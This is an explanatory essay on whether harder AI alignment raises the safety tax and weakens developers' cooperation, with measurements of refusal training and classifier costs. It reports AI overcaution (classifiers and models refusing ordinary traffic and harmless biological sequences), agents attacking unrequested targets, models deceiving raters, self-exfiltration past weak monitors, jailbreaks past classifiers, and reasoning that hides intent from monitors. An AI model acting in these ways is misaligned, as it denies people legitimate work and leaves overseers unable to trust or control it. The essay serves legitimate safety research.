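# Whether harder alignment makes safety costlier and cooperation between AI developers weaker

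## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. It takes researchers, computing power and time, and it can leave the system slower, more expensive or less useful than one whose developers ignored safety. Researchers call these extra resources and lost performance the alignment tax, or safety tax.

Nobody knows how large the tax will be for systems far more capable than today's. Its size matters because several companies are competing to develop such systems, and a company that accepts the tax may fall behind one that does not. If the tax grows with the difficulty of alignment, companies may be least willing to accept it where alignment is hardest, which is also where skipping safety work could do the most harm.

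In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers advance capability no faster than safety work can keep up with. He calls this pacing, and he argued that developers would gain time from a coordinated slowdown without losing their commercial advantage. His argument leaves open whether developers will coordinate, and whether they become less likely to do so as the necessary slowdown gets longer.

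### The alignment tax

On LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place, contributors define the alignment tax as whatever a developer spends or gives up to make a system aligned, beyond what an unaligned one would require. Much of this is not money, and may instead be developer time, extra computation or worse performance. The contributors describe two extremes and expect reality to fall somewhere between them. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximal tax, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that the tax could also be negative, with alignment work leaving a system better than its unaligned counterpart.

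Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, which the summary on the EA Forum describes as persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate to pay it together. The other is to reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on algorithms that people already know how to align or by finding ways to align those that companies already use. Progress on either reduces the need for the other, since a tax close to zero requires hardly any willingness to pay, while a very large one requires nearly every developer to be willing.

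Alignment burdens a company in several ways, and some matter more than others in a race. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time, described three of them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post shared on LessWrong by January 2023. His examples come from models of around the time of the first ChatGPT.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a variant of its language model GPT-3 that learned from human feedback to follow instructions, the model got worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. Leike prefers to measure such a tax by how much more computation the aligned model needs to answer as well as the unaligned one. If it must always write two answers and keep the better, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts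 on one task in ten, the tax is 30% (Leike gives 40%, counting the first attempt as an extra).

A development tax is the effort spent on alignment before release, including software, computing, researchers, and the people who rate the model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the tax would shrink as a proportion as models grew.

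A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between training a model and having an aligned version of it. For GPT-3, the delay at OpenAI was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could do the same work in three months because it could reuse data and code. He warned against assuming this improvement would continue, since at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models and the pipeline will need rebuilding.

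How much each of these matters depends on competition. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to language models, because customers can switch suppliers so easily. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and won more users, though the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence. A company that used an AI system privately for alignment research could tolerate a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of the budget for the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise it only to 11%. Delay would still be a serious problem for such a company. Leike wrote that if alignment research fell behind capability, developers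 would have to slow down or pause, and he expected coordinating this to be very difficult.

### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers intend. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, described a spectrum of possible difficulty, from building a steam engine to solving P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turned this spectrum into a ten-point scale. Each level is defined by the technique that would be sufficient to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

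At level 2, reinforcement learning from human feedback is enough to align a model. People rate the model's answers, and training pushes it toward the kind they rate highly. Diligent developers succeed, and the remaining dangers are carelessness, misuse and badly chosen goals.

Martin assumes that beyond level 3, a capable system that gets perfect ratings from humans has probably learned to produce what raters like, not acquired the goal they had in mind. By level 6, even perfect feedback on the system's behaviour does not remove the deception. Developers then need interpretability tools, which examine the processes inside a model, to detect signs of deception there and train against them.

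At level 9, no alignment technique works on deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading systems, so developers have to replace it with an approach that nobody has invented yet.

The levels are in order but unevenly spaced; Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The scale also ranks techniques without estimating their cost. That cost is fairly easy to judge at the two ends. Human feedback makes a model more pleasant to use, so a developer at level 2 would pay for most of it anyway, whereas a developer at level 9 would have to give up its whole product line. Costs in the middle are less obvious. In a follow-up, *How difficult is AI alignment* (2024), Martin wrote that the costs of making progress and of checking it both climb faster at the higher levels, but this claim needs its own evidence. A one-off research cost, however large, also burdens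 developers differently from a cost that recurs with every model, since anyone can use a solution once its discoverers have published it.

### Races and defection

A development race is a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described how such a race can erode safety. A developer that cuts its safety work gains ground on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. They say a developer cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defects when it lets that level fall. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else.

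A small example with invented numbers shows why sensible companies might all defect. Two developers each have the option of a safety measure that costs 10, counting lost sales. A disaster would cost each of them 100, whichever one caused it. Each developer that skips the measure adds six percentage points to the chance of disaster, which is an expected loss of 6 for itself and another 6 for its rival. One developer's results look like this:

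| | Rival takes the measure | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes the measure | −10 | −16 |
| Developer skips the measure | −6 | −12 |

The developer comes out 4 ahead by skipping the measure, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip and end at −12, when they could have had −10. This result is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. It arises because both would suffer in a disaster, so a developer that skips the measure keeps the whole saving but bears only half of the added danger. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone outside the two companies. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argued in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023) that safety is both expensive and a common good, so nobody has a proper incentive to invest enough in it.

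Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios and list several ways in which real races may be less bleak. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. Being first may not be worth much, since latecomers often profit from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

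### The argument

The argument that harder alignment weakens cooperation joins these ideas in three links:

- The harder alignment is, the more it costs to build a safe system compared with an unsafe one.
- The more safety costs, the more a developer gains by defecting while its rivals hold back.
- The more a developer gains by defecting, the less likely restraint is to last, so it weakens in the worlds that need it most.

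Christiano made nearly this argument in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an undated essay on the website Arbital. He argued that a larger efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems strengthens the incentive to defect, leaves less time for coordination and requires coordination to be more successful. When the gap is large, all three become extremely unfavourable. He thought society had a good chance of handling a gap of 10% but probably could not handle a tenfold one. He estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's economy would multiply its users' share of influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even a few defectors would soon matter a great deal. With a small gap, regulators would need to make things only slightly harder for unsafe projects.

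That reasoning has two limits. Christiano assumes the gap rather than deriving it from the difficulty of alignment, so the link between the two needs separate support. He also makes an exception for a single safety-conscious project whose lead is long enough for it to use slow but safe methods. The argument is therefore strongest when rivals are close together.

The argument also complicates a common way of thinking about the odds of success, which separates the difficulty of the alignment problem from the competence of civilization's response. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He counts capability restraint, the ability to hold off on building what nobody can yet build safely, as part of that competence. If the three links hold, difficulty and competence are not independent, because a harder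 problem would require more restraint and also make restraint harder to achieve.

Whether harder alignment weakens cooperation depends on what "harder" means. It can mean that safety costs more or that skipping safety is more dangerous, and in the two-developer example these have opposite effects. If the cost of the measure rises from 10 to 20, the gain from skipping it rises from 4 to 14. If the cost stays at 10 but the danger doubles, so that skipping adds twelve percentage points, each developer would expect to lose 12 by skipping in order to save 10. Both then take the measure, without any agreement or trust between them. If cost and danger both double, the gain from skipping also doubles, to 8. The argument therefore depends on which of the two rises faster as alignment gets harder, and on where they start.

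Developers, however, act on how much danger they perceive. Martin warns that at the higher levels of the scale, even long, realistic simulations of a system in use, combined with probes of its internals, may give false security. The danger could then grow faster than developers' estimates of it, while they can easily see the cost of safety.

There are two main replies to the argument. One is that a mandate, a rule with penalties that makes every covered developer take the same safety measure, can remove the gain from defection even when the tax is high. For this reason, Leike doubted that competing companies could bear large taxes without enforced universal standards, and Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The other reply is that visible danger changes how much people will give up to avoid it. Martin expected people to become more motivated to stop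 if alignment were shown to be very hard, and one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

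## Whether harder alignment costs more

Harder alignment seems almost by definition to make safe AI more expensive. The cost can be one-off or recurring, and it can come gradually or all at once. These differences matter for cooperation between developers even when the total cost is the same.

### Safety tax functions

In October 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested treating the safety tax as a function of how capable a technology is. A dangerous technology with capability C needs some level of safety, S, to avoid disaster, and the safety tax function gives S for every value of C. Neither quantity has a natural unit, so he measures both by the total effort put into them, in dollars or in months of researchers' time. The tax is the ratio of S to C. If developers have spent $100 million on capability and need to have spent $10 million on safety, the tax is 10%.

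Some safety problems are what he calls once-and-done. Once engineers have error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled signal, they can keep using them at little cost. For such a problem S levels off while C keeps growing, so the tax falls towards zero. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new ways in. S therefore keeps climbing, and the tax stays constant if S grows in proportion to C and rises if S grows faster. Most real problems have something of both. Error-correcting codes take up a little capacity in every message, and individual security holes often have clean fixes. The ten-level difficulty scale does not show which kind of problem alignment is.

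Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. A technology too weak to do harm needs hardly any safety work. Once the technology is mature and researchers have nothing important left to learn about it, it needs only routine precautions. In between, developers have to pay for safety research as well as precautions. There could be several peaks, or there could be none if researchers finished the safety work before they learned to build the technology efficiently.

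He then ranks four features of the curve by how much they affect the difficulty of coordinating. He offers the order as a guess:

1. The height of the peak. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to live with, while one that reaches a thousand times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination.
2. How suddenly the peak arrives. If capability advances in large jumps, nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while after each one.
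3. How long the peak lasts. People may be more willing to make a big effort if they only have to make it once.
4. The long-run level. Competition eventually has time to wear down any precaution that costs a lot.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how safety spending is spread across stages of development. Two technologies each have ten stages, and each requires 100 of capability spending per stage and 200 of safety spending in total. One needs 20 of safety spending at every stage. The other needs 155 at the seventh stage and 5 at each of the others. A developer with 120 to spend each year finishes either technology in ten years, while a rival with the same budget that skips safety finishes 20 months sooner.

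| | Even cost | Short peak |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety spending | 200 | 200 |
| Highest safety spending at one stage, relative to capability | 20% | 155% |
| Delay at an ordinary stage | 2 months | half a month |
| Delay at the worst stage | 2 months | 15.5 months |
| Total delay | 20 months | 20 months |

If safety work takes the same time at every stage, a developer that skips it for one stage gains two months, and rivals who notice can respond at the next stage. If the work has a short peak, skipping it there gains more than fifteen months, which may settle the race before anyone can respond. Good behaviour over the first six stages would be weak evidence of what a developer will do at the seventh, because until then skipping safety for a stage would have gained it only half a month. The peak is also easy to miss in Cotton-Barratt's own measure, which adds up all spending to date. On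 that measure the tax at the seventh stage is only 26%, but the sudden rise from 5% one stage earlier shows the problem more clearly.

So far the curve treats a technology as either safe or unsafe, but more safety work usually means less risk. Cotton-Barratt therefore replaces the curve with a set of contours, each showing how much safety investment keeps the risk below a given level. The contours lie close together when people understand a problem well, and extra spending then mostly protects against accidents. They lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

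Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggest that greatly reducing the risk from AI would take much more safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% if strong international cooperation allowed ten years for safety work, and at 75% if developers made almost no dedicated effort. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his figure as about 45% for something like today's situation, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to get safety measures adopted. These are one researcher's tentative judgements. If they are even roughly right, a modest effort leaves a great deal of risk, and developers who disagree about acceptable risk will also disagree greatly about how much effort to put into safety.

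### Where the peak might be

Unlike most dangerous technologies, AI can do research on itself. The required tax goes up if AI systems learn to automate capability research before safety research, and goes down if the order is reversed. AI systems might also make it easier for companies and governments to coordinate. The height of the peak therefore depends partly on the order in which AI systems gain different skills, and developers have some influence over that order.

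Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak most likely comes when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He has three sets of reasons for this but is not very confident in them.

He expects the tax to be low while AI systems are about as good as humans at research and strategic planning, because such systems have few ways to threaten humanity's existence. An escaped system would struggle to build an independent base of power. It could not easily become a leading AI laboratory, because that takes enormous computing power and a large organisation that would be hard to hide. A system could try to steer a company from within, but the company would be looking for this and would hold nearly all the hard power.

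He expects the tax to have come back down by the time systems are strongly superintelligent. Researchers, or the AI systems working for them, will by then have had a lot of practice aligning systems smarter than themselves. The first safe designs may need heavy supervision, but later ones could think safely by design and need little checking. Everyone would also understand the dangers better, which should make it easier to agree on a high tax if one were still necessary.

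In the period between, systems are dangerous and the methods are still immature. The automation of research is also likely to be most uneven then. Capability research is easier to score with simple measurements, while safety research may require philosophical judgement about which directions are safer, so capability could advance faster than safety. Cotton-Barratt points out that uneven automation could in principle favour safety instead, though the risk that it favours capability would remain.

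His claim about the early period covers only existential danger, and even there it may understate the risk. One reader of a Redwood Research post argued that moderate hacking ability in companies' internal coding agents already makes a model much more likely to copy itself out or operate inside the company without permission. The reader also noted that many of the monitoring systems meant to prevent this are open to attack.

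Others put the main slowdown earlier than Cotton-Barratt's peak. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries halt at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Developers could still confine such systems in secured data centres, though he thinks this would fail against a superintelligence, and could meanwhile use them to work on alignment.

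A draft alignment roadmap by contributors to the same project considers a single responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends that the company, by default, stop advancing its AI once its systems could automate both AI research and continuing safety work, and spend most of its lead at that level. Stopping later would give the company more capable AI to help with safety, but according to the roadmap, human understanding would probably then limit progress, since people would have to check research they could barely follow.

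These plans fit Cotton-Barratt's curve better than they first appear to. His curve gives the safety work that a system of a certain capability needs, while the plans say when developers should do that work. To make mildly superintelligent systems safe, developers have to finish the work before building them, so the peak in safety work comes a step earlier. Capability progress then halts completely, which makes the burden about as sudden as it could be.

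### Solutions that are hard to find but cheap to use

Alignment could be very difficult to solve and still leave no lasting alignment tax. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, says that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might let us build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects its ideas to be simple, like replacing sigmoid with ReLU. Both are formulas that determine how an artificial neuron responds to its inputs, and the switch made deep networks much easier to train without making the code more complicated.

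On this view, almost all the cost of alignment lies in finding a method. Once someone has found one, rivals have little reason to refuse it. The AI 2040 roadmap relies on the same distinction between finding a method and using it when it describes how a leading company might prevent others from building misaligned superintelligence. If the company's alignment method is cheap to use, it can give the method to its competitors and they will adopt it. If the method is expensive to use, competitors that are racing hard will turn it down, and the leader will have to outrun them or find a way to stop them.

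Even if the eventual solution is inexpensive to use, every developer that wants to be safe has to hold back until someone finds it, and those that do not hold back benefit from the search without contributing to it. The roadmap includes a drastic version of holding back, in which the leading company stops scaling, lets itself be overtaken and puts all its resources into safety work that it can hand to whoever is in front. The roadmap describes this as unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company, since chief executives will push hard to stay ahead, and describes competitors as unlikely to apply the work properly.

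Yudkowsky is optimistic about what the textbook would contain, but he does not think we are likely to write it in time. If alignment is difficult in this way, developers face a long delay of unknown length instead of a high permanent alignment tax. A rival can still avoid that delay by going ahead.

### Confining the expense to a few tasks

A very expensive safety measure can also add little to the total cost if developers use it sparingly. Ozzie Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, observes that people who object to costly safeguards usually assume developers apply them to everything an AI system does. He thinks most of the catastrophic risk may lie in less than 1% of tasks. If a fraction f of the work costs m times as much, the total rises by f × (m − 1), so making 1% of tasks ten times as expensive adds 9%. In Gooen's example, making 0.1% of tasks a hundred times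 as expensive adds roughly 10%.

The extra money could pay for more computation to check each action, or for separate models built for transparency and vetted more thoroughly. Some critical tasks are easy to recognise, such as developing the next frontier model or migrating a large company's database. Companies can also arrange their work so that the dangerous part is small, just as firms let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit requests. Gooen suggests that governments might eventually require approved, expensive agents for certain decisions in AI development.

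He accepts that the proposal fails if the risk is spread widely across tasks, though he does not expect it to be. The difficulty of alignment affects how widely the risk is spread. If the main danger is a careless mistake, developers can guess fairly well where a mistake would be disastrous. But a deliberately deceptive system has a reason to do damage wherever supervision is light, which could be in a task that looks ordinary. Harder alignment would then raise both f and m. If 20% of tasks cost ten times as much, the total cost rises by 180%.

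Measuring safeguards by the computation they use also ignores the delays they cause. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) proposes measuring usefulness partly by how quickly a developer makes progress compared with one that ignored the danger from its own systems. A safeguard on 1% of tasks can slow everything down if the other 99% have to wait for them. Developing the next model is one of Gooen's examples of a critical task, and the race depends on it. His proposal is therefore more convincing for a company selling AI services than for one using AI to build better AI, the situation in which Cotton-Barratt expects the peak.

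### Safety work that improves the product

Some safety work recovers its cost by making an AI system more useful. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, points out that constraints are often what make a system worth buying. After only its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text but is of little use for most economic tasks. Training it to follow instructions greatly narrows what it will write and makes its output far more useful. Customers will often accept a less capable system if it is more reliable.

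He adds that companies today gain nothing from some of the abilities in disaster scenarios, such as planning billions of years ahead, so preventing those abilities costs almost nothing. He also thought companies could bear small safety costs because a few conservative technology firms would dominate the market and settle into a slow oligopoly. He believed that OpenAI had held GPT-4 for many months before releasing it. The slow oligopoly he expected looks less likely now, given that the AI 2040 roadmap assumes rivals will overtake even a responsible leader within a year.

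*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025) is a post from AE Studio, a company that funds unorthodox alignment research. It compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 by 2025 after decades of research and public support, and argues that an initial alignment tax is likewise a reason to invest early. Its main example from AI is human feedback, which researchers developed as a safety technique and which the leading companies now use because their products would be uncompetitive without it. The post lists ten papers in which methods with a safety purpose also improved performance. A note adds that such methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

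Lower costs for one technique do not establish that safe AI as a whole is getting cheaper relative to unsafe AI. A reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while the easiest safe form of transformative AI remains harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. Another reader suggested measuring the tax without the methods that pay for themselves, because companies adopt those anyway and cooperation is only necessary for the rest.

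Even human feedback may combine a benefit with a cost. It trains a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and the helpfulness could easily hide what the refusals cost. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) offers a way of separating the two effects mathematically. It treats safety and capability as directions in a model's internal representation and considers small adjustments of limited total size B. If α is the angle between the two directions, the best available safety gain for a given change in capability is

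ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

A developer that insists on leaving capability unchanged sets ΔC to zero, and the formula reduces to B sin α. It can get the full safety gain when the safety and capability directions are at right angles, half when they are 30 degrees apart, and none when they coincide, since any adjustment that changes safety then changes capability equally. The result assumes that such directions exist in a fairly simple form, and it covers only small adjustments to an existing model. It also shows that the tax on a particular safety measure depends on how safety and capability are related inside the model, which need not follow how hard alignment is in general.

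A low cost does not ensure that a company will adopt a measure. Redwood Research distinguishes developers that look for the most safety at the least cost from developers that respond to outside pressure. The second group chooses whatever satisfies regulators, staff or the public, so a measure's cost may matter less than how easily outsiders can understand and verify it.

### When there is no safe version

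All of these cases assume that developers can build a safe system if they put enough into safety. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this is probably false for superintelligence built with anything like modern methods. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes him as expecting that people working with AI on alignment would converge on wrong answers, when the honest conclusion would be to back off. If he is right, the only safety measure left is not to build such a system.

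Yudkowsky's textbook would still solve the problem if it existed, but until then it doesn't matter how little effort it would take to use. Although Gooen's proposal lacks the safe, expensive agent it needs for critical tasks, it can still make the use of weaker systems safer, including those working on alignment. Product improvements may make matters worse, because a more useful system attracts more investment and everyone gives up more by stopping. Millidge's point about abilities without buyers holds up better, since developers lose little by not building something nobody wants. But companies do want superintelligence, even if no one has asked for a system that plans for billions of years.

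A developer can always decline to build a system, so however hard alignment is, avoiding the system's danger never requires giving up more than the system would have been worth to the developer. Once making the system safe would take more than that, harder alignment doesn't add to the loss. This maximum loss depends on what other developers do. If companies stop together, they keep their relative positions and lose only the new system, but a company that stops alone also loses customers and influence to rivals who continue.

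Stopping short of superintelligence could preserve most of the benefits for the world as a whole. Alexander describes a decade in which systems below the limit cure diseases and raise economic output by double- or even triple-digit percentages each year. Mowshowitz thinks the economic projections are too optimistic but that the plan would still work with smaller gains.

The harm from waiting does grow with time. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a plan that allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander is more worried about a very long pause. Advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and the risk of these adds up over time, while further alignment work reduces the danger from AI. He thinks the risks of waiting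 and of proceeding would eventually balance, after decades rather than centuries.

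## What safety measures have cost so far

Developers already use safety measures on the models they sell, so researchers can measure part of the alignment tax directly. Some measures make the model less capable, while others don't change the model but increase computing costs. A measure can also make a system refuse harmless requests, and the users it turns away may switch to a competitor.

### Larger models and smaller taxes

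The first measurements were encouraging. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the easiest ways to make a language model behave like an assistant. They put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate.

The models ranged in size from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did much worse with the prompt, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size.

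In 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported a similar pattern for human feedback, a heavier method. Smaller models lost a great deal of ability on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on questions without examples, and equally well on questions with a few worked examples. This suggests that the training helped models work out what a questioner wants, which raw models often fail to do without examples. Alignment training seems to have made existing ability easier to use, which is valuable to customers, rather than making the models more able.

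Later work was less favourable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which training with human feedback lowered scores on translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they found was merging models, which recovers some of the lost ability by blending parameters from before and after the training. Askell and colleagues had warned that interventions stronger than a prompt might still reduce performance.

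### Safety training in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers train them heavily on problems such as mathematics. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests after that training.

They mainly studied s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They measured its accuracy on competition mathematics, a larger set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. They also gave it 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge how many it answered harmfully.

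The safety training made five passes through 1,000 examples. In one set, DirectRefusal, each example has a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before answering.

| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
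| Or trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but left it less accurate than it had been before any reasoning training. On the 30 competition problems, its correct answers fell from 12 to 4. Reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

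Safety training took little computing time, about 10 minutes on eight processors with the short refusals and about 15 minutes with the longer ones. Nearly all of the safety tax was lost ability, which would mean lower benchmark rankings for a developer and worse answers for its customers.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more models built from the same base model. Training on short refusals lowered one model's score on the science questions from 55.6% to 40.4% and the other's from 49.5% to 34.9%. The base model had scored 40.4%, so all three reasoning models ended up scoring no higher than it did, as though the refusal training had undone the gains from the reasoning training.

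Results with the reasoned refusals varied much more. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 lost only one point, possibly because another R1 model had written the examples in a style of reasoning like its own. However, its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These figures are best read as the losses from crude safety training. Huang and colleagues used a simplified procedure with a small set of examples, and they did not mix reasoning problems back into the safety training, although a similar step had recovered most of InstructGPT's losses years earlier. SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs. They describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when a developer does reasoning training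 and safety training one after the other.

Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one group freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while it trains the rest for safety. Another found that shorter chains of safety reasoning give a better balance than long ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a short warm-up on safety reasoning, then selecting moderately difficult examples, then training with rewards that a program can check. The 2025 survey found that earlier remedies had reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

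*SAVeR²* defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training, and counts it as zero if performance does not fall. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but it leaves out the research needed to find a method that works, which in a race could set a developer back more than the drop in performance.

### Screening requests and answers

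A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and have other models check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers, because it trains the checking models on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a prototype to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

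Anthropic then paid outsiders to try to break the prototype. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours and earning $95,000 between them. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly any forbidden question. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot.

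Sharma and colleagues improved the prototype by using smaller checking models and greatly expanding the list of harmless subjects. The improved version blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same improvements to the prototype's wider list of prohibited subjects, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

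A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through a piece of computer code, or to have the model answer in code words that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic first responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which increased the computation required by half.

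Two changes then reduced the extra computation. First, a small classifier checked every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic, to a larger classifier. The team later replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
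|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The advertised fortyfold saving is relative to the system that uses the most computation. Relative to the earlier system, the saving is about 29-fold. If that system added about as much computation as the 2025 version, the newest one would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal rate fell less than the two papers' headline figures suggest. The 2025 paper reports 0.38% and the 2026 paper 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the earlier system when they tested it alongside the new one.

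The evidence on safety is also weaker than the table suggests. The final breach rate is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts, and specialists working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Still, Anthropic got a system that is probably at least as strong for a small fraction of the computing cost.

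### The customers a safeguard turns away

A classifier can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse many legitimate questions about toxic chemistry, because very few chatbot users ask about it. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved system increased wrongful refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

Biologists can face the same problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which three Anthropic models judged whether biological sequences were dangerous. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 0.0%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of the toxins, 82.8% and 76.4%, so Sonnet's users lost almost six times as much work for about the same amount of caution. The refusals were also of little use for screening, because refusing a sequence does not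 show that the model recognised it as dangerous.

Safety training may hinder safety work itself. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderating online content, excluded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from its main comparison after the model failed to respond to more than 90% of items. The paper attributes this to the model's strong safety training. However, most of the failures were empty replies, which can have other causes, so the figure is weak evidence that safety training hinders moderation.

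Losing users is probably the form of the tax that matters most in a race, because a rival gains them. A company can use a few per cent more computation without its customers noticing, but a biologist whose assistant refuses to work on a third of her harmless sequences will look for another assistant.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

People or other models can check a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but developers can lose this check without meaning to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training which rewards only correct final answers can cause the reasoning to drift away from readable English. Rewarding the reasoning itself can make it reflect less faithfully how the model reached its decision. Even using the reasoning to find and fix flaws in training tasks might, over several rounds of training, favour models whose reasoning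 reveals less.

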